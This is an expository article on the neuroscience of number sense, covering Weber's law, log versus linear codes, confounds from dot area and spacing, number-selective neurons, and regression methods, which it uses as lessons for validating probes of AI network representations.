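# Lessons from the neuroscience of number for validating learned representations

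## Number sense and the problem of correlated quantities

Numerosity is the number of items in a set as a person or animal perceives it, without counting or number words. People can usually tell at a glance which of two flocks of birds is larger, and monkeys, crows and fish can make similar comparisons. Neuroscientists have looked for the neurons behind this ability for more than twenty years, and they have faced one objection throughout. A larger set usually also covers more area or packs its items more tightly, so a neuron that seems to respond to number may be responding to one of those quantities. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of objection when they claim that activity inside a network represents the truth of a statement, an intention to deceive, or an awareness of being tested. The research on number provides a long record of tests for such claims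 and of how each test can mislead.

### The approximate number system

Psychologists attribute number sense to an approximate number system, a proposed faculty, shared by humans and many animals, that estimates numerosity with an error that grows with the number. Most of the evidence comes from patterns of mistakes. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) describes a standard test in which a monkey sees a set of dots and, after a short delay, a second set. It must respond if the two numbers match and hold back if they differ. Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the numbers widens, so 5 is easier to tell from 9 than from 6. This is called the numerical distance effect. The numerical size effect is that, for a fixed gap, mistakes become more common as the numbers grow, so 5 and 6 are easier to tell apart than 25 and 26.

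Weber's law describes both effects with one equation, ΔS/S = k, where S is the reference quantity, ΔS is the smallest change an observer can reliably detect, and the constant k is the Weber fraction. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can reliably tell 10 dots from about 12, and 50 dots from about 60.

"Reliably" hides a convention, and many studies avoid it by treating the Weber fraction, written w, as a measure of internal noise. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015), in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, give a formula for how often an observer will pick the larger of two sets, n₁ and n₂. In an equivalent notation it reads:

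P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. If w = 0.20 and an observer compares 10 dots with 12, the difference is 2 and the noise term is 0.20 × √244, or about 3.12. Their ratio is 0.64, so the observer should be right on 74% of trials. For 20 against 24, the difference and the noise both double, so the answer is again 74%. Accuracy rises to about 99% for 10 against 20. It falls to 63% for 20 against 22, although the difference is still two dots, as it was for 10 against 12.

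Measured Weber fractions vary much more than this. *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) puts the figure for human adults at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. Nieder, using the matching task with 4 to 30 dots and a different way of calculating the fraction, reports 0.55 for both humans and two macaques, and 1.42 for two crows. *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018) pooled more than 68 experimental studies and found values from under 10% to over 60% among young adults alone. A Weber fraction therefore depends on the task and the displays as well as the observer. Performance that follows Weber's law also does not prove that the observer used number, because the law holds for loudness, duration and many other quantities. An animal that compared total dot area could produce a Weber curve too.

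The law also fails at both ends of the range. People recognise sets of up to about four items immediately and almost without error, an ability called subitizing. *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel* reports an error rate below 3% for sets of fewer than five. People estimate the size of larger sets. In very large sets, the dots crowd together and become more like a texture, and Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, note that the detection threshold then grows with the square root of the number.

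Whether subitizing is a separate mechanism is still an open question. *Ratio dependence in small number discrimination is affected by the experimental procedure* (Agrillo, Piffer and colleagues, 2015) cites studies that found ratio effects among the numbers 1 to 4, where exact perception should show none. Dehaene allows that subitizing may be the most precise end of the approximate number system, and observes that animals' performance is often continuous across the whole range. The question matters in practice because the early monkey experiments used mainly 1 to 5 dots, and most of those numbers fall inside the disputed range. Dietrich and colleagues advise leaving such small sets out of any test of the approximate number system.

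### Two codes, nearly the same errors

Two standard accounts explain why error depends on the ratio of two numbers. Both assume that a set of n dots produces an internal value that fluctuates around an average from one occasion to the next.

On the logarithmic account, the average is log n and the spread is the same for every number. The distance between two sets on this internal scale is log n₂ − log n₁, which equals log(n₂/n₁), so only the ratio matters. On the linear account, the average is n and the spread is w × n. With w = 0.20, ten dots produce a spread of 2 and twenty dots a spread of 4. Doubling both numbers doubles both the gap between them and the spread, so the comparison is as hard as before.

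The accuracy formula above belongs to the linear account. Its logarithmic counterpart is Φ( log(n₂/n₁) / (w√2) ), for n₂ larger than n₁ and with natural logarithms. For 10 against 12, both formulas give 74%. For 10 against 20, the linear formula gives 98.7% and the logarithmic one 99.3%. Since experimenters estimate w from the same data, a slightly different w can remove much of that difference. Choices between dot displays therefore probably cannot distinguish the two accounts, and Dehaene made much the same point in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003).

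Dehaene thought that neurons could settle whether the brain's number scale is logarithmic or linear. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller had recorded from cells in monkeys whose firing depends on numerosity. Plotted against number on a linear axis, the cells' response curves were lopsided and differed in width. On a logarithmic axis, they were symmetrical and had the same width for all the numbers tested. However, a power function fitted only slightly worse, and the numbers ranged only from 1 to 5. Dehaene also reports a deeper objection from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, that a neuron acting as an ideal detector would show the same lopsided curve if it read from a linear scale whose noise grew in proportion to number. Dehaene replied that this puts another, unobserved representation behind the recorded one, and that the same step could then be repeated forever. His reply works as a description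 of the recorded cells but is weaker as an argument about their inputs.

Later evidence is divided along the same line. The neural evidence leans towards a logarithmic scale, while the behavioural evidence does not settle the question. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, neurons' discrimination between numbers was most even on a logarithmic scale, out of four scales compared. *Response to Comment on Log or Linear* (Dehaene, Pica and colleagues, 2009) defended a logarithmic reading of how the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, place quantities along a line, while *More linear than log* found that a linear model better explained young children's placements. Two different codes can produce almost identical choices, which makes it hard to infer a system's internal representation from its behaviour.

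### Why constant area makes size a cue

Looking inside the system does not help if the stimuli are badly chosen. Suppose an experimenter keeps total area constant to rule it out as an explanation. If eight dots of 20 mm² each cover 160 mm², sixteen dots must measure 10 mm² each to cover the same area. Dot size now predicts number perfectly, so a monkey that always chose the display with the smaller dots would appear to be judging number perfectly.

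Other choices only move the problem. The table shows what happens to round dots when their number doubles from 8 to 16.

| What the experimenter keeps constant | Area of each dot | Total area | Total circumference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each dot | unchanged | doubles | doubles |
| Total area | halves | unchanged | rises by 41% |
| Total circumference | falls to a quarter | halves | unchanged |

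Every row contains at least two changes that an observer could use in place of number. Total area equals the area per dot times the number of dots, so when the number changes, total area, area per dot, or both must change too. The same holds for spacing, because the region the dots span equals the space per dot times the number. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* states the general rule that each such feature of the whole array equals the matching feature of a single item multiplied by number.

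Harvey and Dumoulin (2017), in *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses*, measured these leftover cues in five commonly used kinds of display. The area of each item correlated with the logarithm of number at −0.89 when total area was constant, and total area correlated with it at 0.93 when item size was constant. The first figure understates how closely item area depends on number, since item area falls exactly as 1/n. The coefficient falls short of −1 only because it measures fit to a straight line and this relation is curved.

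Experimenters know about these correlations and design their stimuli to reduce them. In *Large Number Discrimination in Newborn Fish*, the task was to tell 7 dots from 14. Matching total area would tend to put the smallest dots in the larger set, so the researchers matched it fully in only a third of the training pairs, and to 85% and 70% in the others. They also put the biggest dot in the larger set half of the time. Matching overall space makes density differ with number, and matching density makes space differ, so half of the displays controlled space and half controlled density. Each of these adjustments still leaves some other cue slightly informative about number.

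Nieder defends the usual compromise of controlling one property after another in separate displays and checking that responses stay the same across all of them. An observer who relied on dot size alone would fail wherever dot size was uninformative. Dietrich and colleagues report the main objection, which is that observers may switch cues, using size where size is informative and area where area is. The method therefore rules out any single continuous magnitude as the explanation, but not a flexible mixture of several. This is one reason later researchers built displays that vary the cues independently and then separated the cues' effects statistically.

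Human perception of number is itself biased by other features of a set. *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity* (Bertamini, 2023) lists item size, area, regularity and clustering among them. In the Solitaire illusion, marbles of one colour grouped in the centre of a board look more numerous than equally many of another colour split into small groups around them. The illusion persists with only six of each, when viewers can see that the numbers are equal. A neural response that shifts somewhat with dot size can therefore still be a response to number, since a brain area that produces a biased estimate should show that bias.

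### Three claims about a representation

An artificial neural network is built from simple units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from its inputs. The units are arranged in layers, and activations pass from layer to layer between the input, such as an image or a text, and the output. Researchers can record every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

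An audit examines an AI system to establish whether it has a stated property, such as a hidden goal. Auditors often ask whether the system's activations carry a signal for something they care about, such as whether a statement is false. If the false statements in the test set contain more negations than the true ones, an auditor can mistake a negation signal for a falsehood signal, just as a researcher can mistake a response to dot size for a response to number.

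"The network represents number" can mean that the network's activity varies with number, that number can be read from that activity, or that the network uses this information. Neuroscientists have long conflated such claims. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions that help to distinguish them.

Activity varies with number if the average response changes when the number does. A neuron that fires 20 times a second for eight dots and 30 times for sixteen meets this standard, whatever causes the change.

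Number is readable if a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a property from activity, can recover it on examples outside its training data. Researchers call a decoder for an artificial network a probe. Number can be readable from a population of cells even when no single cell indicates it precisely. It may not be readable from a cell whose average response clearly changes with number if that response varies too much from trial to trial. Pohl and colleagues express readability as I(s;r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the property s and I(s;r) is the part of that uncertainty that the response r removes. A value of 1 means perfect recovery.

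A perfect score does not rule out a confound, a property that varies with the one under study and could explain the result instead. To test for one, Pohl and colleagues use a conditional version of the score, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), where n is the rival property. If s is number and n is dot size, it measures how much the activity reveals about number once dot size is known. In the display with constant total area, dot size fixes number completely, so H(s|n) is zero and the fraction is undefined. No later analysis can then separate number from dot size, however much data the experiment yields, so different displays are needed.

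A system uses number if changing the activity that carries information about number changes what the system does. That information can be present without being used. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that carries information only because activity spills over from the area that uses it. The best evidence of use comes from changing the activity itself while keeping the stimulus and task the same.

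In artificial networks too, information can be readable from activations that have little effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision networks trained to count objects. The count was readable in the middle layers from the CLS token, an element that gathers a summary of the image, but transplanting the token's activations from one image to another affected the answer only in the final layers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a starker case in two-layer networks that process nested brackets. Nesting depth was readable, but deleting the directions that carried it had almost no effect. When a single link was cut, through which the network looked up the most recent unclosed bracket, performance collapsed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal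 Training* (2026) describes a related mismatch in a much larger model, Chameleon-7B. A probe worked across a wide band of early layers but did not show which layer would respond most strongly to intervention.

Showing that a system uses some activity does not settle what that activity represents either. If a network answers "which set has more?" by comparing dot sizes, then disturbing its record of dot size will change its answers about number. Pohl and colleagues recount that stimulating or silencing parts of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, disrupts number tasks, but researchers still disagree about whether the activity there represents number alone or a blend of number and spatial size.

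## Neurons that respond to number

The simplest claim about representation is that neural activity varies with number. Neuroscientists have tested it mainly by recording from single cells while an animal looks at dots. Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller published such an experiment in 2002, and many later studies reuse parts of its design.

### The match-to-number task

Two rhesus monkeys learned the matching task described earlier, known as delayed match-to-number. A trial began when the monkey grasped a lever and fixed its gaze on the centre of a screen. Half a second later, a sample display of one to five dots appeared for 0.8 seconds. A one-second delay followed, during which the monkey had to remember the number of dots. To earn a reward, it had to hold the lever until a display with the same number appeared, and then let go. Half of the trials were matches, so guessing would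 give 50% correct. During the recordings, a non-matching display differed from the sample by only one dot.

The sample and the test were never the same image, so the monkey could not succeed by matching images. The one-second gap let the researchers separate a cell's response to the visible dots from its activity while the monkey remembered them.

In the standard displays, dots of five sizes fell at random on a grid. Area, circumference and density therefore tended to rise with number. Seven sets of control displays changed some of these relations:

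| Display type | Total area | Total circumference | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | rises with number | rises | rises |
| Equal area | constant | rises | rises |
| Equal circumference | falls | constant | rises |
| High density, low density | rises | rises | constant |
| Dots in a line, dots in a polygon, mixed shapes | rises | rises | rises |

The monkeys had trained only on the standard displays, yet they did about as well on the control displays. This is good evidence that they were not relying on any one of these quantities.

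### Selecting the neurons

The researchers recorded from 352 randomly chosen cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They used a two-way analysis of variance to decide which cells responded to number. This statistical test splits the variation in a cell's firing into parts due to the number of dots, the type of display and the interaction between the two. The interaction measures whether the effect of number differs between display types. A cell counts as responding to number alone if it has a significant effect of number, no significant effect of display type and no significant interaction.

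Suppose a cell responds to the total area of the dots, not their number. In standard displays it fires 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 times a second for one to five dots, and in equal-area displays it fires 15 times a second throughout. Averaged over both types, its rate rises from 10 to 20, so it would pass a test for number alone. Its overall average is 15 for each type, so a test for display type alone would show no difference. Only a test for the interaction between number and display type would show that its rate rises with number in one type of display and not in the other.

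Activity varied significantly with number in 131 of the 352 cells (37%) during the sample and in 111 (32%) during the delay. Of the 131, 22 also showed an effect of display type or an interaction, so 109 cells (31% of all those recorded) met the full criterion while the dots were visible. In area 7a of the parietal cortex, activity varied with number in only 16 of 222 cells.

The criterion can rule out a rival explanation, such as density, only if the display types vary that property separately from number. One of the published example cells responded almost identically to high-density and low-density displays, so density does not explain its response. Total area still could, because it rises with number in both types of display. Finding no significant effect of display type is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a small effect can be missed when there are few trials per cell.

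### Peaked tuning and the logarithmic axis

A tuning curve plots a cell's average response against a property of the stimulus. The prefrontal cells had peaked curves. Each fired most for one number, called its preferred number, and progressively less for numbers farther from it. A cell that preferred three would respond fairly well to two and four, and weakly to five.

This pattern can account for the errors that psychologists had measured. Neighbouring numbers excite many of the same cells, so they are easy to confuse, which produces the numerical distance effect. The curves also widen as the preferred number grows, so those for larger numbers overlap more, which produces the size effect.

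Such curves look lopsided on a linear axis and symmetrical on a logarithmic one. For example, suppose a cell prefers four dots, and its response halves when the number changes by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The halfway points are then 2.67 and 6. On a linear axis, these lie 1.33 below the peak and 2 above it, so the curve falls more gradually towards large numbers. A logarithmic axis puts equal ratios at equal distances, which makes the curve symmetrical. A cell that prefers two dots and follows the same rule has halfway points at 1.33 and 3. Its curve is half as wide as the first cell's on a linear axis and equally wide on a logarithmic one.

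Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, measured how well a symmetrical bell curve fitted the cells' average responses when number was plotted on an ordinary axis and on a logarithmic one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit for activity during the sample was 0.72 on the ordinary axis and 0.89 on the logarithmic axis. For activity during the delay, it was 0.84 and 0.96. The curves were no more compressed during the delay than during the sample, so the compression probably arises when the animal sees the dots, not while it remembers them.

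Nieder and Miller also checked the ratio rule directly. If the rule holds, the lower cut-off times the upper cut-off equals the square of the preferred number, as 2.67 × 6 equals 4², so dividing the product by the square should give 1. They found 1.10 for the sample and 1.02 for the delay. The bell-curve fits are better evidence, because this check is not very demanding. A curve that was symmetrical on an ordinary axis, with cut-offs 25% below and above the peak, would score 0.94, and the measured values varied by about 0.1 from one preferred number to another.

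Peaked tuning is also harder to establish at the ends of the tested range. During the sample period, 54 of the 131 cells preferred one dot and 27 preferred five. For these 81 cells, the experiment could show only one side of the tuning curve. A cell that fired most for five dots, for example, might have fired even more for eight. The evidence for a true peak comes from the 50 cells that preferred two, three or four.

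Researchers usually sort the cells by preferred number, scale each cell's responses so that the lowest is 0% and the highest is 100%, and then average the curves. This would produce a peak even from random noise, because every curve has a highest point. The informative part of the average is the steady decline on either side of the peak, which noise would not produce.

Later recordings tested a wider range of numbers. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, a review of this research, shows a prefrontal cell tested with 1 to 30 dots that responded most to six, both while the dots were visible and during the delay. Because the test included many numbers on either side of six, the peak cannot be a result of where the range ended.

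### Cells that rise or fall steadily with number

Not all number neurons have a preferred number. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal region where each cell responds to a limited patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. They showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots inside each cell's receptive field for 0.4 seconds. The monkey then only had to look at a target on the opposite side of the screen.

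The number of dots predicted the size of the reward. In each block of trials, one standard number appeared half the time and earned 0.10 ml of fluid, while the other numbers earned 0.15 ml. The standard changed between blocks, so the same number could predict a smaller reward in one block and a larger one in another. A cell that responded to expected reward would have changed its response to that number between those blocks.

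Roitman and colleagues found that firing varied with number in 35 of 57 cells (61%), and the choice of standard number made no difference in 34 of these. Thirty of the 35 responded most to either 2 or 32 dots. When the researchers fitted a line to each cell's firing, they found that it rose significantly with number in 14 cells and fell significantly in 17. The average change between 2 and 32 dots was about 20 spikes a second in either direction. In 14 cells tested with all the control displays mixed together, colour had a significant effect, but total dot area, dot size and density did not. The effect of number remained when the analysis included all these features.

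These cells resemble a stage in an earlier model by Dehaene and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux. The network in that model first represents every object with the same amount of activity, whatever its size. "Summation units" then add up this activity, so their output grows with the number of objects. A last layer turns the total into peaked responses.

Subtracting one rising response from another can produce a peak at a particular number. For example, one cell might reach 20, 60, 90, 100 and 100% of its maximum response for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dots, while a second cell, which needs more dots before it responds, reaches 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100%. If the first cell excites a third and the second inhibits it, the third receives a net input of 20, 50, 40, 10 and 0%, which peaks at four dots. Other pairs of cells would give peaks at other numbers. This requires responses that level off or begin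 at a threshold, because the difference between two straight lines is another straight line, which has no peak.

One aspect of the timing of LIP responses fits this account. Responses to different numbers began to diverge at about the same time (in the rising cells, roughly 40 milliseconds after the dots appeared), which suggests that the brain sums the items instead of counting them one by one. But the recordings do not show that LIP cells send input to the cells with peaked tuning. Roitman and colleagues mention another explanation for the falling responses. LIP helps plan eye movements, and if each dot is a possible target, more dots could leave less activity for each.

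Differences between the experiments may also partly explain why some responses change steadily with number and others peak. Roitman and colleagues note that earlier recordings by Nieder and Miller had found that only 10 of 77 LIP cells responded to number, and that those cells had peaked tuning. Those experiments placed one to five dots near the centre of gaze, whereas most LIP cells respond to the periphery. The range of numbers tested also matters, because a cell's response would seem to fall steadily across 2 to 32 dots if it preferred one dot, and to rise if it preferred 50.

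### Animals without number training

All these monkeys had either learned to judge number or seen it predict a reward. Months of training can change what neurons respond to, so the task might have produced the cells' responses to number. Viswanathan and Nieder tested this in *Neuronal correlates of a visual “sense of number”* (2013) by training two monkeys to match displays by colour. The dots came in five colours and in numbers from one to five, and the monkeys learned to release a bar when the second display was the same colour as the first. One monkey was right on about 98% of trials and the other on about 99%.

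The researchers recorded from 268 prefrontal cells and from 238 cells in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), at the bottom of the groove that also contains LIP. Number significantly affected 38 of the prefrontal cells (14%) and 32 of the VIP cells (13%). About 10% of the cells in each area met the stricter criterion of being affected by number but not by display type. When the researchers shuffled the number labels and repeated the test 506,000 times, 1% of the results were significant, as expected by chance. Colour, which the monkeys needed for their task, affected slightly fewer cells than number did. The number signal appeared after a median of 71 milliseconds in VIP and 124 milliseconds in the prefrontal cortex, so it may arise in the parietal cortex and pass forwards.

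However, the second display always matched the first in both colour and number or in neither, so the monkeys could have answered correctly every time by using number instead of colour. Viswanathan and Nieder therefore added trials with only black dots, on which the monkeys could use only number. They scored 44% and 59%, neither reliably different from chance, so they are unlikely to have learned the number rule. But the check took up only part of two sessions, and the monkeys may not have carried a habit learned with coloured dots over to black ones.

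The same two monkeys then learned to match by number, which took 30 and 41 sessions. Viswanathan and Nieder (2015), in *Differential Impact of Behavioral Relevance on Quantity Coding*, returned to the same recording sites, though not to the same individual cells, and compared the results:

| | Before number training | After number training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cells that varied with number | 14% | 20% |
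| Prefrontal cells with no effect of display type | 10% | 13% |
| VIP cells that varied with number | 13% | 11% |
| VIP cells with no effect of display type | 10% | 9% |

The increase in the prefrontal cortex was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). But the prefrontal cells whose firing varied with number became better at separating their most and least preferred numbers, while those in VIP did not. The width of the tuning curves hardly changed in either area. Training seems to strengthen a prefrontal signal that already exists.

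Adult monkeys have still seen many groups of objects, so younger animals provide a stricter test. *Numerosity as a visual property* cites recordings of number-selective cells in newly hatched chicks, as well as in crows that had no number training. In *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish*, Luu, Nadtochiy and colleagues (2024) imaged nearly the whole brain of zebrafish three, five and seven days after fertilisation. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, and these carried a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The fish saw one to five dots, whose size and spread varied in several ways. Using a similar criterion to the one used in monkeys, the researchers kept cells that showed an effect of number but no effect or interaction involving the dots' size or spread.

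On average, about 1,300 of 14,000 active neurons responded to number in three-day-old fish, and 550 of 17,000 did so at seven days, of which chance alone could account for up to 170. No study had shown that fish under seven days old can tell numbers apart, so the neurons seem to appear before the behaviour does.

It is less certain what these cells respond to. At three days 96% of them responded most to a single dot, and at seven days 86% still did. A single dot has no neighbours, so a display of several dots cannot be matched to it for spacing. A cell that responds to an isolated object would look like a cell that prefers "one". The same ambiguity affects monkeys, in which "one" was also the most common preference, but in the 2002 experiment 38% of the cells that varied with number preferred two, three or four. In the fish, the evidence for number comes from the small minority of selected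 cells that responded most to several dots, which grew from 4% at three days to 14% at seven.

### Other formats and other senses

A cell that responds similarly to three dots shown together and three shown one after another is hard to explain by spatial cues, because total area and spacing, which are always present when dots are shown together, need not be present in a sequence. Sequences have other confounds, such as total duration and rhythm, but these are absent from the simultaneous display.

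*Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports that the activity of 37 of 376 crow neurons (10%) varied with number during the memory delay, whether the birds had seen the items one after another or all at once. Only 13 neurons were sensitive to both number and format.

The review of cross-modal research describes an experiment that extended the test beyond vision to sound. Monkeys either saw one to four dots appear one at a time or heard one to four pulses of sound. After a delay, they had to decide whether a display of dots had the same number. Nieder recorded from the prefrontal cortex and from the floor of the intraparietal sulcus, the groove that contains VIP. The activity of some cells varied with the number of sounds, some with the number of visible items, and some with both.

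The cells that responded to both dots and sounds cannot be measuring dot area, since a sound has none. But after three pulses, a trained monkey knows that it should respond to three dots, and it may imagine or expect that display during the delay. A cell active then could represent the coming picture rather than number. Recordings from animals without number training avoid this problem, but those experiments used only dots.

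A number signal also should not depend on where the dots appear on the screen. In *Spatial Neuronal Integration Supports a Global Representation of Visual Numerosity*, Viswanathan and Nieder mapped the receptive fields of cells in the prefrontal cortex and VIP. They found number selectivity wherever a cell's receptive field lay, and also in cells that had none. By contrast, the LIP cells whose firing rose or fell steadily with number responded to dots within their own receptive fields, as cells at an early summing stage might.

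### Number neurons in people

Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people. They depend on patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes for medical reasons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018), Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain, while nine patients did simple mental arithmetic (Quanta Magazine, *Why the human brain perceives small numbers better*, 2023). Some cells responded to numbers of dots, and a separate group responded to written numerals.

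The cells that responded to dots showed a distance effect, with weaker activity for numbers further from their preferred one, whereas the cells that responded to numerals were categorical and showed no such graded response to neighbouring numerals. Kutter and colleagues suggest that the code for numerals may have developed out of the code for sets. The separation between the two groups also counts against the idea that the dot-sensitive cells were responding to patients silently naming the number, since a name should have activated the same cells in both formats.

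The group's 2023 study covered larger sets. In a University of Bonn statement on the study, Nieder explained that a cell tuned to seven items also fires for six and eight, but more weakly, and more weakly still for five and nine. The study found a difference between small and large numbers, which supports the view that subitizing has a mechanism of its own. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, found cells that respond to empty sets and to the numeral 0. An empty display is the only one with nothing to see, so a cell might respond to that absence rather than to the number zero. The responses to zero fitted into a graded order with those to other numbers, which is some evidence that they represent number.

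### What agreement adds

The human, monkey and crow recordings match closely. Nieder points out that the tuning curves in all three species are peaked, and wider for neurons that prefer larger numbers. The crow neurons are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird brain that lacks the layered structure of the primate cortex. Zanon, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, conclude that the differences in brain anatomy favour separate origins for such abilities over a shared ancestor. If so, peaked tuning is probably a good general way to tell quantities apart.

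Because the results agree across several species, a fault in one laboratory's equipment or an oddity of two particular monkeys could not explain them. The studies are less independent than their number suggests, since Nieder is an author of most of the monkey and human studies described here. But van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in the Netherlands, in *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex*, and the LIP and zebrafish recordings also come from other groups. The LIP recordings also show cells whose responses vary with number, though the shape of the response is different.

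Replicating a result does not remove an error that all the studies share. If some cells respond to a mixture of dot size and spacing that stays correlated with number in both the standard and control displays, those cells can pass the two-way test in every species. Similarly, if an auditor uses one set of test sentences and finds the same "falsehood" signal in five language models, all five may be responding to negation.

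Similar analysis can also make results look more alike than they are. Selecting cells with the same test, sorting them by preferred number and rescaling their responses to the same height brings out any peaked shape in the data and hides how weak or variable the original responses were.

Experiments with sounds and sequences provide stronger evidence than another set of dot recordings would, because they replace one group of confounds with another, and a cell that still responds to the same number has passed a different test. However, the monkeys in the sound experiment had been trained on number, so the strongest evidence against spatial confounds and the strongest evidence against training effects come from different experiments.

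## Separating number from area, density and spacing

Control displays that keep one quantity constant at a time cannot rule out a response to a mixture of cues, so researchers have also varied every cue over a wide range and estimated how strongly each one affects the response.

### Three axes and a weight for each

Nicholas DeWind and colleagues published an influential version of this approach in 2015. They had to solve a statistical problem first. Any two of number, total area and dot area fix the third, so a regression that includes all three has no unique solution. As *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* explains, it could credit the same choices to number or to a combination of the two areas. DeWind and colleagues therefore described each display by three quantities that can vary independently:

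- **Number:** how many dots there are.
- **Size:** the area of each dot multiplied by the total area of the dots.
- **Spacing:** the area of the field that contains the dots multiplied by the field area per dot.

When the number of dots is fixed, size changes as the dots grow or shrink, and spacing changes as they spread out or move closer together. On logarithmic scales, number, size and spacing form three perpendicular axes, and each familiar cue is a weighted sum of them. For example, the logarithm of total area is half the logarithm of size plus half the logarithm of number.

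Take the earlier example of two displays with equal total area, and suppose that both fill a field of 4,000 mm².

| | Display A | Display B | B ÷ A | Log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Area of each dot (mm²) | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total area (mm²) | 160 | 160 | 1 | 0 |
| Field area (mm²) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Field area per dot (mm²) | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | −1 |
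| **Size** | 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Spacing** | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | −1 |

This conventional control changes size and spacing by as much as it changes number, but in the opposite direction. Doubling number while holding size and spacing constant would require shrinking each dot to 14.1 mm², which raises the total area to 226 mm², and enlarging the field to 5,657 mm². All four familiar cues would change by a factor of √2. In the 2015 displays, number still correlated with total area (0.44) and dot area (−0.44), but had almost no correlation with size (0.00) or spacing (−0.01).

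A regression then estimates how much each axis affects a person's choices:

P(choose B) = Φ( β₀ + βₙ log₂ Rₙ + βₛ log₂ Rₛ + βₚ log₂ Rₚ )

Rₙ, Rₛ and Rₚ are the ratios of number, size and spacing between B and A, and β₀ is any general preference for one side of the screen. A positive size weight βₛ means the person tends to see larger dots as more numerous, and a positive spacing weight βₚ means the same for spread-out dots. The number weight βₙ measures acuity and is inversely proportional to the Weber fraction. Under the logarithmic formula given earlier, a Weber fraction of 0.20 corresponds to a number weight of about 2.45. Someone with that weight and no biases would choose display B 99% of the time. Size and spacing weights of 0.5 each would reduce the sum from 2.45 to 1.45, and the person would then choose B 93% of the time.

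The weights also show what an observer who used some other cue would look like. The table gives the relative weights for several strategies.

| What the observer compares | Number | Size | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total circumference | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| Total area | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Density of dots | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| Area of each dot, choosing the smaller | ½ | −½ | 0 |

All five observers have a positive number weight, so that weight alone is weak evidence that an observer uses number. The stronger evidence is that the other two weights are close to zero. Even then, we can't tell from the regression how the observer reached a choice. An observer who divided total area by dot area would have exactly the weights in the top row.

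The method also does not fully rule out that people switch between cues. If someone chose the larger total area on half of the trials and the smaller dots on the other half, the two size weights would roughly cancel. But researchers can check for this, because that person would do badly whenever dot sizes differed greatly between the displays, in either direction.

Estimated weights depend partly on the displays. DeWind and Brannon reanalysed data from 57 people who had compared dots in two widely used sets of displays. The original analysis had found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the two sets. In the reanalysis, Weber fractions did correlate across the sets, but only at 0.34. Spacing weights correlated at 0.48, and size weights barely correlated (0.05).

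The reanalysis also changed which participants to exclude. The original researchers had removed ten people who did not score reliably above chance, but a person can use number and still score below chance. In one of the two sets, the size ratio between displays could be as large as 75 to 1, while the number ratio could be as small as 1.14 to 1. If a pair had both of these ratios and the display with fewer dots had the larger dots, a person with a number weight of 2.45 and a size weight of 0.1 would be right 44% of the time.

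### Sensory integration theory

Titia Gebuis and Bert Reynvoet drew a more radical conclusion from such biases. According to their sensory integration theory, people judge number by weighing several visual cues together and have no mechanism that extracts number independently of those cues.

Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, showed 29 adults arrays of 12, 20, 28, 36 or 44 dots for 0.3 seconds and asked them to type how many they had seen. No single visual cue explained as much as 1% of the variation in number across the displays. For each number, the researchers then compared estimates for displays where a cue was above its average with estimates for displays where it was below.

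People gave higher estimates when the dots had a smaller total area (by 1.0 to 2.8 dots, depending on the number shown) and when density was lower (by 0.9 to 2.4 dots). They usually also gave higher estimates when the outline around the whole set was larger (by up to 1.3 dots). These three findings are not independent, because Gebuis and Reynvoet defined density as total area divided by the area inside the outline, so a bias from one cue could appear as a bias from another.

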